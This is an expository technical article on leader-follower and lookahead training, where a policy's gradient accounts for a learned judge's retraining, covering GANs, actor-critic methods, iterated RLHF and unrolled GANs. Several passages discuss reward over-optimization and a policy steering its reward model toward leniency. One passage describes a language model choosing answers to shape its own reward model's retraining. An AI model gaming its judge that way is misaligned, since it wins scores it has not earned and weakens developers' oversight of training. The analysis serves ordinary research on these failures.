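# Leader-follower and lookahead methods for training a policy against a learned judge

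## Training a policy against a judge that is also learning

Engineers often train one machine-learning system, the policy, to produce outputs that score well with a second system, the judge, which is itself still learning. The judge estimates something that is hard to measure directly, such as whether an image could pass for a photograph or whether a person would prefer one answer to another. Changes to the policy alter the data the judge learns from, and updates to the judge alter which outputs score well. Ordinary training updates each system as though the other would stay fixed. Leader-follower and lookahead methods instead update one system in a way that accounts for how the other will respond.

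In every case, the policy has parameters θ (for a neural network, its weights) and the judge has parameters φ. Training raises the policy's objective J(θ, φ), which is mainly the average score the judge gives to the policy's outputs, and lowers the judge's loss L(θ, φ), which measures the judge's errors. Most of the difficulty arises because both functions depend on both sets of parameters.

### A generator and its discriminator

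Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the generative adversarial network, or GAN. Its generator (the policy) turns random noise z into a sample G(z), for instance an image. Its discriminator (the judge) takes a sample x and outputs D(x), the probability that x came from the real data. They compared the pair to counterfeiters and police. The discriminator's loss is the usual one for a classifier that sorts real samples from generated ones, with E standing for an average:

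L(θ, φ) = −E[log D(x)] − E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

In the simplest version, the generator maximizes this same quantity, so J = L. The game is then zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. This version trains badly because the discriminator initially rejects the generator's samples with near certainty. The term log(1 − D(G(z))) then goes flat, and the generator receives almost no gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested maximizing J = E[log D(G(z))] instead, which keeps the same resting point and gives a stronger gradient early in training. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) points out that with this change the game is no longer zero-sum and no single value function describes it. Games in which the two objectives differ in any such way are called general-sum.

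### An actor and its critic

In reinforcement learning an agent acts in an environment and collects rewards. Actor-critic methods split the work between an actor (the policy), which chooses actions, and a critic (the judge), which estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ. The critic learns by comparing its estimate with the reward that arrives plus its own discounted estimate for the next step. Its loss in squared form is

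L(θ, φ) = E[(E[r + γQ(s′, a′)] − Q(s, a))²]

and it depends on θ because the actor's choices decide which states and actions turn up. The actor's objective J(θ, φ) is the average value that the critic assigns to the actor's choices.

*Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (Pfau and Vinyals, 2016) explains that how much harm a poor critic does depends on the method. Some methods use the critic only as a baseline to reduce noise, so even a bad critic leaves the policy gradient unbiased. Other methods train the actor directly to increase the critic's estimates. A wrong estimate can then produce a policy that never explores, and so never gathers the experience that would correct the critic.

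Pfau and Vinyals also showed that a GAN is an unusual kind of actor-critic method. In the equivalent environment, an action sets every pixel of an image. The environment shows either that image or a real one, at random, and gives a reward of 1 for a real image and 0 otherwise. A critic that predicts this reward acts as the discriminator, and an actor trained to increase the critic's predictions acts as the generator, provided the actor cannot see which image appeared and the critic uses the classifier's loss. The actor cannot affect the reward, so the true policy gradient is zero everywhere, but the critic cannot learn this from examples. It learns whatever features are associated with real images, the actor moves toward those features, and the critic soon lowers its predictions for images that have them. On this account, the two losses in a GAN conflict because no action can increase the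 reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning better actions do exist, and the two losses usually complement each other.

### A language model and its reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, trains a language model (the policy) on people's preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model (the judge) learns a score r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x, usually by fitting the rule that the chance of preferring one answer rises with the difference between the two scores. Reinforcement learning then raises the language model's average score. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, write the objective as

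J(θ, φ) = E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(policy ‖ reference model)

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from that of a reference model, and β sets the price of moving.

If the reward model stays frozen, its loss L does not depend on θ. Developers often retrain it, though, because optimization moves the policy toward answers unlike those in the comparison data, so the reward model scores kinds of text it wasn't trained on (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*). Iterated RLHF samples new pairs of answers from the current policy, collects preferences on them, refits the reward model and then optimizes the policy again. L then depends on θ, as it does in a GAN, because the judge is trained on the policy's answers.

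### Ordinary alternating training

In all of these settings the standard procedure repeats the same cycle:

1. Draw outputs from the current policy, and gather the outside information that only the judge receives (real images, rewards from the environment, human comparisons).
2. Hold θ fixed and move φ down the gradient of L, for one or more steps.
3. Hold φ fixed and move θ up the gradient of J, for one or more steps.

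The ratio of judge updates to policy updates varies a good deal. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed several discriminator steps per generator step but used one in their experiments because it required the least computation. Wolf and colleagues ran 6,000 steps of policy optimization between retrainings of the reward model.

Step 3 is a myopic update because its gradient treats φ as a constant, although φ will change as soon as the new θ produces new data. Taking more judge steps beforehand gives the policy a better-trained judge to optimize against, but the policy's gradient still lacks the reaction term, the part that passes through the judge's response.

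### Best responses, and why moving first matters

The judge's best response φ*(θ) is the set of parameters it would reach if trained to convergence against a fixed policy. For a GAN, the best response has a closed form. Where real samples have density p_data(x) and generated ones p_G(x), the ideal discriminator outputs p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_G(x)). It therefore outputs one third for a kind of image that the generator produces twice as often as it occurs in the data. Goodfellow and colleagues substituted this formula into the zero-sum game and found that the generator's best choice is then to match the data exactly, at which point the discriminator outputs one half everywhere. Their proof assumes unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its best response at every step, and it does not carry over to training the weights of real networks.

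A Nash equilibrium is a pair (θ, φ) in which neither player gains by changing its own choice while the other's stays fixed. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player, the leader, chooses first, knowing that the other, the follower, will respond to its choice. When the policy leads, it maximizes J(θ, φ*(θ)), and the judge plays φ*(θ).

The order of moves can change the outcome, as in this small game. The leader picks a row, the follower picks a column, and each cell lists the leader's payoff and then the follower's.

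| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

The leader does better with Up than with Down in either column. If both players choose at once, the leader plays Up, the follower's best response is Left, and the leader earns 2. But if the leader commits to Down and the follower sees it, the follower's best response is Right and the leader earns 3.

The outcome (Down, Right) is not a Nash equilibrium, because with the column fixed at Right the leader would earn 4 by switching to Up. A myopic update makes this switch, the follower then moves to Left, and the leader's payoff falls back to 2. A leader that accounts for the follower's response compares 2 for Up with 3 for Down and stays at Down.

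The leader can get a still higher payoff by committing to a mixture of rows. In the game above, playing Up two-thirds of the time gives the leader 3⅔. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) analyzes a nearly identical game, in which the follower's payoff in the last cell is 1 instead of 2, and finds that the leader gets 3.5 by playing each row half the time. Both figures assume that an indifferent follower picks the column the leader prefers. When mixtures are available, moving first never leaves the leader worse off than in a Nash equilibrium of the simultaneous game, and in a zero-sum game it gives no advantage. Garrido-Merchán adds the condition that the follower must be able to observe the commitment.

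Researchers disagree about which system is the leader. *Bilevel Policy Optimization with Nyström Hypergradients* (Prakash, He and colleagues, 2025) makes the actor the leader and trains the critic toward its best response, and Gauthier and colleagues likewise make the language model the leader. Pfau and Vinyals did the reverse, writing the discriminator or critic as the outer problem. Garrido-Merchán treats the designer of a reward model as the leader and the language model as the follower. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens*, a survey by Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), lists one method in which a policy and its reward model play against each other simultaneously. The training schedule partly settles which system leads, because a system that trains close to convergence between the other's updates behaves like a follower.

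### The failures that prompted these methods

GANs suffered from mode collapse, in which the generator produces samples from only a few modes, or variations on a single sample. A mode is a cluster in the data, such as the images of one particular digit. Goodfellow and colleagues warned in 2014 against training the generator too far without updating the discriminator. In *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks*, Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) traced the problem to the myopic update, which treats the discriminator as fixed. Against any fixed discriminator, the best possible generator puts all its output on the one point that the discriminator rates most likely to be real, so every ordinary generator step is a partial collapse toward that point. The discriminator then lowers its rating of the point, and the generator moves to another. When they trained a standard GAN on eight clusters arranged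 in a ring, the generator circled from cluster to cluster and never placed much probability on more than one at a time.

Some measures of distance between distributions tolerate missing clusters, but GANs probably drop modes because of the training procedure. Goodfellow argues in his tutorial that the objective is not the cause, because GANs still drop modes when they minimize a divergence that heavily penalizes missing any part of the data, and they often cover fewer modes than the generator has room for.

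Language models have a corresponding problem called reward over-optimization, where pushing the judge's score higher makes the answers worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Enough human labels would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. They labeled 100,000 comparisons with it, trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels, and optimized policies against the proxies. The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score followed d(α − β log d). When they instead sampled n answers and kept the one the proxy scored highest, it followed d(α − βd), which peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting level at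 twice that distance.

Gao and colleagues treat score inflation, the amount by which the judge's average score (the proxy) exceeds the true average value (the gold score), as a sign of how far the policy exploits the judge. Inflation was almost the same for policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, so the larger policy did not exploit a frozen judge more, though two sizes are weak evidence. Random error in the proxy cannot explain the decline in true value. If the proxy were the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise, more optimization would still raise the true value, only by less than it raised the proxy. A decline requires other errors, such as ones that appear only once the policy has moved far from the answers that people compared.

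More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proved in a simplified model that the gain in true reward cannot exceed roughly σ√(2·min{K, log(pM)}). Here K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Past a budget of about log(pM), further optimization adds no gain and risks harm, and doubling the useful budget requires squaring pM. Their experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter model in place of the human and up to 300,000 comparisons, fit this form closely (R² between 97% and 99%).

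The proof assumes that whoever picks the pairs for comparison has no information about their true rewards. Iterated RLHF deliberately breaks that assumption by drawing new comparisons from a policy already shaped by earlier labels. Wolf and colleagues found that retraining reduced over-optimization over four rounds, but some remained in every design they used, and the gains levelled off after about three rounds.

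### What foresight might do

In both failures, the policy moves toward outputs that the current judge overrates, and the judge corrects its scores only afterwards. The methods in this field try to reduce this by including the judge's later correction in the policy's gradient. This might work for GANs because a generator gains little by concentrating its samples on one point if its gradient accounts for the discriminator lowering its score there.

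However, the same gradient counts every other effect that the policy's outputs have on the judge, including effects that make the judge more lenient. Steering means choosing outputs because of how they will change the judge when it is next trained, and a policy can steer toward a more accurate judge or a more lenient one. Gauthier and colleagues argue that a policy with full foresight corrects itself, because it discounts answers that the reward model currently overrates. But the effective reward they derive for such a policy also gives an answer a bonus if training on it pushes the reward model toward overrating that answer.

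Ideally, training would settle at an honest equilibrium, with no score inflation and no true loss. True loss is the gap between the policy's true average value and the best it could reach. It is an open question whether foresight leads the policy there by making it do what the judge was meant to reward, or instead makes it better at getting unearned scores.

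## The reaction term: what a policy's gradient leaves out

The reaction term accounts for the change in the policy's score that comes from the judge retraining on new outputs. A myopic update omits this term because it treats the judge as fixed. Leader-follower and lookahead methods differ mainly in how they compute or approximate it.

### Deriving the leader's gradient

When the policy leads and the judge plays its best response φ*(θ), the policy's objective depends on θ alone:

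F(θ) = J(θ, φ*(θ))

The chain rule splits its gradient into two parts, where the subscript on ∇ names the parameters that vary while the others stay fixed:

∇F = ∇θJ + (dφ*/dθ)ᵀ ∇φJ

The first part is the myopic gradient. In the second, the matrix dφ*/dθ records how each of the judge's trained parameters would move if θ moved slightly. Nobody has a formula for φ*(θ) when the judge is a neural network, but the implicit function theorem gives its derivative anyway. At the best response the judge's loss is at a minimum, so its gradient in φ is zero:

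∇φL(θ, φ*(θ)) = 0

This holds for every θ, so the left-hand side stays at zero as θ changes. Differentiating it with respect to θ gives

∇²φθL + ∇²φφL · dφ*/dθ = 0

Here ∇²φφL is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how sharply the judge's loss curves. Solving for dφ*/dθ and substituting the result into the chain rule gives the total derivative:

∇F = ∇θJ − (∇²φθL)ᵀ (∇²φφL)⁻¹ ∇φJ

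The reaction term is the minus sign and everything after it. Its mixed second derivative, ∇²φθL, measures how a change in the policy alters the gradient that the judge trains on. The inverse Hessian converts that altered gradient into a movement of the judge's resting point, which is small where the loss curves steeply and large where it is nearly flat. ∇φJ measures how the policy's average score would change as the judge moves.

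Gauthier and colleagues derive the same formula for a language model and its retrained reward model, then rewrite it in terms of each answer's influence. An answer's influence is the shift in the judge's trained parameters when that answer counts slightly more in the training loss. It equals minus the inverse Hessian times the gradient of the loss on that answer. The matrix dφ*/dθ is then the average of these influences, each multiplied by the gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to θ. This form is useful because text is discrete. One can differentiate a generated image with respect to θ because it varies smoothly, but for a sentence one can differentiate only its probability.

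The derivation requires a smooth loss and an invertible Hessian. Gauthier and colleagues assume strong convexity, which guarantees that the judge has exactly one best response, but they acknowledge that this assumption fails for large neural reward models.

### A worked example

Zheng, Fiez and colleagues (2021), in *Stackelberg Actor-Critic*, give an example small enough to solve by hand. An actor makes a single choice, a number θ between −1 and 1, and earns the reward −θ²/5, so the best choice is 0. The critic can represent only straight lines through the origin and estimates the reward as φθ. It trains on the actor's current choice alone. The two objectives are

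J = φθ and L = (φθ + θ²/5)²

The critic's loss reaches zero when its line passes through the true reward at the actor's choice, which gives the best response φ* = −θ/5. At that point the pieces of the formula are:

- myopic gradient: ∇θJ = φ = −θ/5
- effect of the critic on the score: ∇φJ = θ
- Hessian: ∇²φφL = 2θ²
- mixed second derivative: ∇²φθL = 4φθ + 6θ²/5 = 2θ²/5
- reaction term: −(2θ²/5) · (1/2θ²) · θ = −θ/5

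The two gradients add up to −2θ/5, the slope of the true reward. At θ = 0.5, the myopic gradient is −0.1 and the true slope is −0.2. The critic's line is a chord from the origin to the reward curve, half as steep as the curve's tangent at the same point. The reaction term makes up the difference because it accounts for how the chord tilts further downward as θ grows.

The example also shows two ways the formula can fail. At θ = 0 the critic predicts zero whatever φ is, so its loss is flat in φ and the Hessian, 2θ², is zero and can't be inverted. The formula also assumes that the critic is near its best response, and can give the wrong direction when it isn't. Take θ = 0.5 again but let φ be −0.5, five times too steep. The myopic gradient is then −0.5, which points toward the optimum, but the reaction term is +0.7, so their sum, +0.2, points away from it.

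A more flexible critic avoids the second problem. In *Characterizing the Gap Between Actor-Critic and Policy Gradient*, Wen, Kumar and colleagues (2021) studied critics that store a separate value for each state-action pair. If such a critic trains on the mix of states and actions that the current policy produces, and every pair has some chance of occurring, the total derivative equals the gradient of the true reward, even when the stored values are wrong.

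In general, ∇F is the gradient of the score the retrained judge would give. It matches the gradient of the true reward only if retraining would remove the judge's errors about the policy's outputs, or at least the errors that vary with θ.

### When the term vanishes

In a zero-sum game J and L are the same function, so ∇φJ equals ∇φL, which is zero at the judge's best response. The judge has already minimized the quantity that the policy is trying to raise, so a small change in φ leaves that quantity unchanged to first order. The reaction term is therefore zero there, and the myopic gradient equals the leader's full gradient. This is Danskin's theorem, which John Danskin published in 1967.

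For a zero-sum GAN, Metz and colleagues point out that the unrolled gradient equals the ordinary one with no simulated discriminator steps, and also with infinitely many if the ordinary discriminator is trained to convergence. Lookahead therefore changes a zero-sum generator's gradient only between these extremes, while the discriminator has not yet converged. It also affects whether training converges, because the second derivatives of F and J differ even where their gradients are equal.

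In a general-sum game, ∇φJ need not be zero. Even when no small change in φ would lower a reward model's loss on people's preferences, some small change may still raise the average score of the policy's answers. GANs with the modified generator loss are also general-sum, and Fiez, Chasnov and Ratliff (2019) observe in *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* that regularization often makes adversarial training general-sum too.

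In a general-sum game the reaction term can therefore change which policy is best. In the example of Zheng and colleagues, both updates stop at θ = 0, but moving the peak of the reward makes them stop at different points. Let the reward be θ − θ²/2, which peaks at θ = 1 with a value of 0.5, let θ range from 0 to 3, and keep the critic φθ. The critic's best response is now φ* = 1 − θ/2. The myopic gradient equals φ, which stays positive until θ = 2, so a myopic actor passes the peak and stops at θ = 2, where the reward is 0, the same as at θ = 0. The reaction term is −θ/2, which makes the total derivative 1 − θ, so an actor that follows the total derivative stops at the peak.

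The myopic resting point is a Nash equilibrium because the critic's estimate of the actor's choice is exactly right and, with φ = 0, the actor expects the same score from every choice. The peak, with φ = 1/2, is the Stackelberg equilibrium, and a myopic actor placed there would leave it at once. Wang, Zhang and Ba (2019), in *On Solving Minimax Optimization Locally*, make the general point that local Stackelberg equilibria of a general-sum game need not be resting points of ordinary gradient training, so the leader should follow the total derivative.

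### Ways to compute it

A judge with a million parameters has a Hessian with a trillion entries, so inverting it directly is impractical. Zheng and colleagues instead use the conjugate gradient method, which solves a linear system iteratively and needs only one Hessian-vector product per step. Each product takes about 1.5 times as much compute as an ordinary gradient, so a leader update with ten steps takes about as much as 15 ordinary gradients. Five steps are often enough. Training took only about twice as long overall, because collecting experience took more time than computing gradients.

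Because a neural judge's Hessian may be close to singular, Zheng and colleagues add a constant λ to its diagonal before solving. A very large λ turns the update back into the myopic one. In their continuous-control runs with the basic actor-critic algorithm, they set λ to 500, which more than halves the contribution of every direction whose curvature is below 500.

Sampling introduces further errors. The reaction term multiplies several averages together, one of them inverted, so substituting a noisy estimate for each gives a biased result. Zheng and colleagues call this substitution a heuristic and leave open how the batch size affects it. Wen and colleagues note that the critic's loss depends on θ partly through which states the policy visits. Their sampled estimate omits that part of the mixed derivative because one cannot differentiate through a batch that has already been collected.

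Unrolling avoids the inverse. The training code simulates K of the judge's updates and differentiates through them, at a cost that grows in proportion to K. It can follow the optimizer that the judge really uses (Metz and colleagues unrolled Adam, a common one) and does not need a converged judge. Its main error is short-horizon bias. Suppose that the judge starts at its best response, its loss is quadratic and it learns at rate η. In a direction where the loss has curvature h, K simulated steps recover this fraction of the full response:

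1 − (1 − ηh)ᴷ

In the −θ²/5 example the curvature is 2θ². With θ = 0.5 and η = 0.1, one step recovers 5% of the reaction term, ten steps 40% and fifty steps 92%. At θ = 0.1, ten steps recover only 2%. A short unroll therefore captures what the judge learns quickly but misses most of what it learns slowly. If the judge takes only ten steps before the next policy update, a ten-step unroll is accurate for that interval, but it omits slow changes that build up over many updates.

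Unrolling a single step from the best response amounts to replacing the inverse Hessian with the learning rate. Gauthier and colleagues make nearly the same simplification by treating the Hessian as the identity matrix. They also ignore how training the judge on one answer changes its scores for other answers. The resulting estimate needs only one extra gradient per sample, but it also needs the answer's true value, which is what the judge is meant to estimate. Their "lookahead" version replaces the true value with the change in the judge's score between its last two checkpoints, which assumes that the next retraining will move scores the way the last one did.

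| Method | Extra cost per policy update | Main errors |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse-Hessian solve | About 15 gradients with ten solver steps | Assumes a converged judge; λ shrinks the term; sampling bias |
| Unrolling K steps | Grows in proportion to K | Misses slow responses |
| First-order estimate | About one gradient per sample | Ignores curvature and effects on other answers |

### Other kinds of foresight

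Training the judge for more steps between policy updates does not add the reaction term to the policy's gradient. In a zero-sum game, the omission stops mattering once the judge converges, by Danskin's theorem. But in the shifted example above, it matters even though the critic is at its exact best response at every moment, and the myopic actor still ends at 2.

In extragradient, both players take a trial step, compute their ordinary gradients at the trial point, and apply those gradients from where they started. Each update therefore accounts for where the opponent is heading, but not for how the opponent's move would change if the player chose differently. Wang and colleagues class extragradient among the methods that do not account for the order of play. It diverged in their test on a two-variable zero-sum game whose solution is the origin, as did plain gradient training. The Lookahead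 optimizer is a separate method that takes several ordinary steps and then moves a saved copy of the parameters part of the way toward the result, without differentiating through either player's response.

The discount factor γ gives reinforcement learning a different kind of foresight from the reaction term. An actor with γ close to 1 may plan hundreds of steps ahead in its environment while its updates treat the critic as fixed. The actor in the −θ²/5 example makes one choice and has no later rewards, but its reaction term is as large as its myopic gradient. The two kinds of foresight overlap if the judge is retrained during an episode. Ordinary reinforcement learning on long-run reward could then find outputs that change the judge in the policy's favour, even though no one had computed a reaction term.

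A language model writing an answer might also work out that developers will use the answer to retrain a reward model, and choose its words with that in mind. It would need some knowledge of how its developers train it and a learned tendency to act on that knowledge. Metz and colleagues suggest that unrolling lets the generator "see into the future". The training code looks ahead by simulating the discriminator's updates, and the generator's weights change according to the result. The generator itself only turns noise into images. Adding a reaction term to the update does not by itself give a model knowledge of its training, and a model that already reasons about its training could still do so without the term.

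## Unrolled GANs: differentiating through the discriminator's next updates

Unrolling computes the reaction term by simulating the judge's next few updates and differentiating through them. Metz and colleagues credit earlier work with the idea, including a 2010 analysis of one simulated step in small matrix games. Their contribution was to apply it to GANs, where both players are neural networks, to address mode collapse.

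### The algorithm

One round of training has four steps:

1. Copy the discriminator's parameters φ into a temporary set φ⁰, and draw a batch of real images and a batch of noise.
2. Train the copy for K steps against the current generator, with φᵏ⁺¹ = φᵏ − η∇φL(θ, φᵏ).
3. Score the generator with the trained copy φᴷ, differentiate that score with respect to θ through all K steps, and update θ.
4. Discard the copy, and update the real discriminator by one ordinary step.

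The generator therefore climbs a surrogate objective:

J_K(θ, φ) = J(θ, φᴷ(θ, φ))

The copy's final parameters depend on θ because the copy trained on the generator's samples, so the gradient again has two parts:

∇θJ(θ, φᴷ) + (dφᴷ/dθ)ᵀ ∇φJ(θ, φᴷ)

The first part is a myopic gradient taken against a better-trained discriminator. The second is the reaction term, counted over K steps. The response dφᴷ/dθ starts at zero, because φ⁰ does not depend on θ, and builds up one step at a time:

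dφᵏ⁺¹/dθ = (I − η∇²φφL) · dφᵏ/dθ − η∇²φθL

Each simulated step shrinks the discriminator copy's accumulated response to θ, more so in directions where the loss curves steeply, and adds the new effect of θ on the copy's training gradient. Software computes the result by backpropagating from the final score, which requires keeping every intermediate copy in memory.

At K = 0 the surrogate is the ordinary GAN objective. As K grows, the copy approaches its best response and the surrogate approaches the leader's true objective. In a zero-sum game the reaction term then vanishes, as the previous section explained, leaving the myopic gradient against a fully trained discriminator. That gradient can still differ greatly from the ordinary one, which uses the current discriminator.

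### Partial collapse in a two-outcome example

Suppose the real data contain two kinds of image, A and B, in equal numbers, and the generator controls only the share p of its samples that are A. The current discriminator gives A a 0.6 probability of being real and B a 0.4 probability. In the zero-sum game, the generator then earns −log(1 − 0.6) = 0.92 for each A and 0.51 for each B. Its average reward, 0.92p + 0.51(1 − p), increases linearly with p, so the best generator against this discriminator makes only A. Each ordinary gradient step moves part of the way there, so a myopic step is a partial collapse. If the generator reached p = 1, the discriminator's best response would give A a one-third probability of being real and B a probability of 1, and the next steps would push the generator toward B. Lookahead counters the collapse by including the discriminator's response in the generator's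 gradient.

Now let the generator look ahead. The discriminator stores a separate log-odds value for each kind of image and learns at a rate of 1. The share of A that maximizes the surrogate depends on the number of simulated steps:

| Simulated steps K | Best share of A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 76% |
| 2 | 59% |
| 5 | 51% |
| Converged | 50% |

Lookahead reduces the pull toward A because making more of A lowers the discriminator copy's rating of A before the copy scores the generator. With a single step, the generator's best share of A is still 76%, because the step corrects only part of the discriminator's initial error. The excess over 50% comes from rewarding the generator for samples whose ratings the discriminator is slow to lower.

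### The original experiments

The first test used the ring of eight clusters on which an ordinary GAN circled without converging. Both networks were small, with two hidden layers in the generator and one in the discriminator. With ten unrolling steps, the generator quickly spread its samples over the ring and converged to the data distribution.

The second test paired a recurrent generator, which drew an MNIST-style handwritten digit one column of pixels at a time, with a convolutional discriminator. Under ordinary training the generator collapsed and cycled through digit-like blobs. With 20 unrolling steps its samples appeared to cover the whole dataset, though Metz and colleagues judged this by eye.

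For the third test, they stacked three random MNIST digits into the color channels of one image, giving 1,000 possible combinations, or modes. They drew 25,600 samples from each trained generator, used a separate classifier to read the three digits, and counted the modes that appeared at least once. They also measured the KL divergence between the generator's distribution over modes and a uniform one. Networks of reasonable size covered all 1,000 modes without unrolling, so they shrank the networks until ordinary training failed. The discriminator was a quarter or half the size of the generator.

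| Unrolling steps | Modes, quarter-size discriminator | KL | Modes, half-size discriminator | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.6 | 5.99 | 628.0 | 2.58 |
| 1 | 65.4 | 5.91 | 523.6 | 2.44 |
| 5 | 236.4 | 4.67 | 732.0 | 1.66 |
| 10 | 327.2 | 4.66 | 817.4 | 1.43 |

The drop from 628.0 to 523.6 modes at one step is smaller than the standard error of the first figure (141). The gain at ten steps is much clearer for the quarter-size discriminator. Metz and colleagues suggest that unrolling effectively increases the discriminator's capacity, because the unrolled copy can react to the generator's current mistakes.

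The mode counts overstate coverage, since a mode counts as covered if it receives just one of 25,600 samples. If the divergences are in natural-log units, a generator that put every sample on one mode would score log 1000 = 6.91. A score of 4.66 is equivalent to spreading samples evenly over nine or ten modes, and 5.99 to two or three. With the half-size discriminator, the equivalents are about 76 modes without unrolling and 240 with ten steps. Unrolling improved coverage in both cases, but with the weakest discriminator most of the generator's output was still on very few modes.

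In a fourth test, Metz and colleagues checked for a subtler kind of collapse. They trained on MNIST digits, each in one random color, and measured the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a distance between distributions, where lower is better) between real and generated colors. One unrolling step made the match worse at all three network sizes, and they suspect that a single step introduces oscillations. Five steps improved the match at all three sizes, lowering the divergence from 0.073 to 0.049 for the smallest networks. With ten steps, the smallest networks had a divergence of 0.075, no better than with ordinary training.

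The last test used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and a network that already trained fairly well. Samples from generators trained with 0, 1, 5 and 10 unrolling steps looked equally good. To measure diversity, the experimenters took real training images and searched for the generator input that reproduced each one most closely. The average squared error fell from 0.0231 without unrolling to 0.0181 with ten steps. Ten steps gave the closest match of the four settings for 61% of the images, and training without unrolling did so for under 1%. Distances between random pairs of generated images also came closer to those in the real data with more unrolling steps.

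The generator's objective in the recurrent and CIFAR-10 tests was based on log D(G(z)), the modified loss that makes a GAN general-sum, so the argument that the reaction term vanishes at convergence doesn't apply to those tests.

### How much of the gain comes from the reaction term

Unrolling trains the generator against a better-trained discriminator and includes the discriminator's response in the generator's gradient. To separate these effects, Metz and colleagues ran a control on the ring in which they simulated the discriminator's steps as before but blocked differentiation through them. The generator still trained against the unrolled discriminator, but its gradient left out the discriminator's response.

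At first the control performed as well as full unrolling, and both needed three unrolling steps to become stable. The experimenters suspected that the problem was so easy that the discriminator nearly converged between generator updates, which would leave the reaction term close to zero. They then made the discriminator lag by taking five generator steps for every discriminator step. Full unrolling then converged with five unrolling steps, while the control needed ten.

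On this problem, when the discriminator was out of date, the method needed twice as many simulated steps to work as well without the reaction term. When the discriminator was nearly converged, the term made no difference. The image tests did not include this control, so the published results don't show how much of the gains on images came from the reaction term and how much from the better-trained discriminator.

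Another variant replaced the current discriminator with an ensemble of five past ones. Training was less stable when the ensemble's members were older. Metz and colleagues hypothesize that a discriminator is accurate only in the regions where it trained, so the generator can exploit an old one's errors without correction. They suspect that new discriminators then overcompensate, and the system diverges.

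### Covering the data or evading the discriminator

Metz and colleagues explain that, with unrolling, the generator will seek steps that the discriminator "will have a hard time responding to". Two kinds of generator fit this description. One matches the data, so in the zero-sum game no discriminator can push its score below a fixed floor. The other makes unrealistic samples that its particular discriminator cannot learn to reject within K steps, or cannot represent at all. The surrogate rewards both because it contains only the copy's score. In the two-outcome example, it favors an even split only when K is large.

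The ring result is consistent with the generator covering the data's modes, since its samples ended up on the real clusters. The stacked-digit count is weaker evidence because the classifier assigns a digit to every channel, however malformed, so a generator that scattered poor images widely would also raise the count. The distances between pairs of generated CIFAR-10 images are more reassuring, as they moved toward those of real images.

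In *VEEGAN*, Srivastava, Russell and colleagues (2017) later compared their own GAN variant with a five-step unrolled GAN and others, measuring sample quality separately from the number of clusters found. A sample counted as high quality if it fell within three standard deviations of the nearest cluster center. On a ring of eight clusters, the unrolled GAN found 7.6 on average, but only 35.6% of its samples were high quality. The ordinary GAN scored 99.3% by putting everything on a single cluster. On a five-by-five grid, the unrolled GAN found 23.6 of 25 clusters with 16% high-quality samples. Srivastava and colleagues attribute this coverage to "highly dispersed samples" that represent the data poorly. The unrolled GAN found none of the ten clusters in a harder, 1,200-dimensional problem.

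Dispersed samples could be a form of evasion, if the discriminator is slow to correct samples between clusters, or they could come from a generator that had not finished learning. An experimenter could tell these apart by freezing the trained generator, training a fresh and larger discriminator on its samples, and seeing how easily the new discriminator rejects them. Neither Metz and colleagues nor Srivastava and colleagues report such a test. Their results show that unrolling discourages the generator from concentrating on one output, but a generator can spread out its samples without making them realistic.

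### Cost and later use

Unrolling's memory use and computation both grow in proportion to K. Chavdarova, Pagliardini and colleagues (2020), in *Taming GANs with Lookahead-Minmax*, measured a computation ratio of about 22 to 4 between 20-step unrolling and ordinary training on MNIST. Srivastava and colleagues found their five-step version "a few orders of magnitude slower" than the alternatives. Five extra steps should add far less time than that, so the slowdown may reflect the implementation.

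Chavdarova and colleagues scored generators by the Fréchet Inception distance (FID), which compares real and generated images using the features of a separate, fixed network. The generator never trains against that network, so FID provides a check independent of the discriminator. Lower scores are better. On MNIST, 20-step unrolling improved the FID from 0.094 to 0.077, while Lookahead-Minmax, their version of the Lookahead optimizer, reached 0.053 with almost no extra computation. When they averaged each generator's weights over training, a common practice, the three methods scored almost the same, at 0.031 for ordinary training, 0.030 for unrolling and 0.029 for Lookahead-Minmax.

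On CIFAR-10 their networks were too large for full unrolling to fit in memory, so they used an approximation that avoids the second derivatives. Its FID of 21.0 was within the noise of ordinary training's 21.4. This result is weak evidence about the reaction term because the approximation leaves out most of it, but the memory limit shows how quickly full unrolling becomes impractical.

Methods that need less computation also did well against mode collapse. The method in *PacGAN* (2017) shows the discriminator several samples at once, so it can recognize fakes by their lack of variety. In a repeat of the stacked-digit test with Metz and colleagues' small networks, packing four samples covered 667 modes with the quarter-size discriminator, against 327 for ten-step unrolling. With the half-size discriminator, packing covered between 820 and 867 modes, depending on how many samples it packed,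 about the same as unrolling's 817. The unrolling figures were taken from the published results, not rerun, and the packed networks trained five times as long. Longer training alone does not explain the large gap at quarter size, because an ordinary GAN with the same extra training covered only 78.5 modes.

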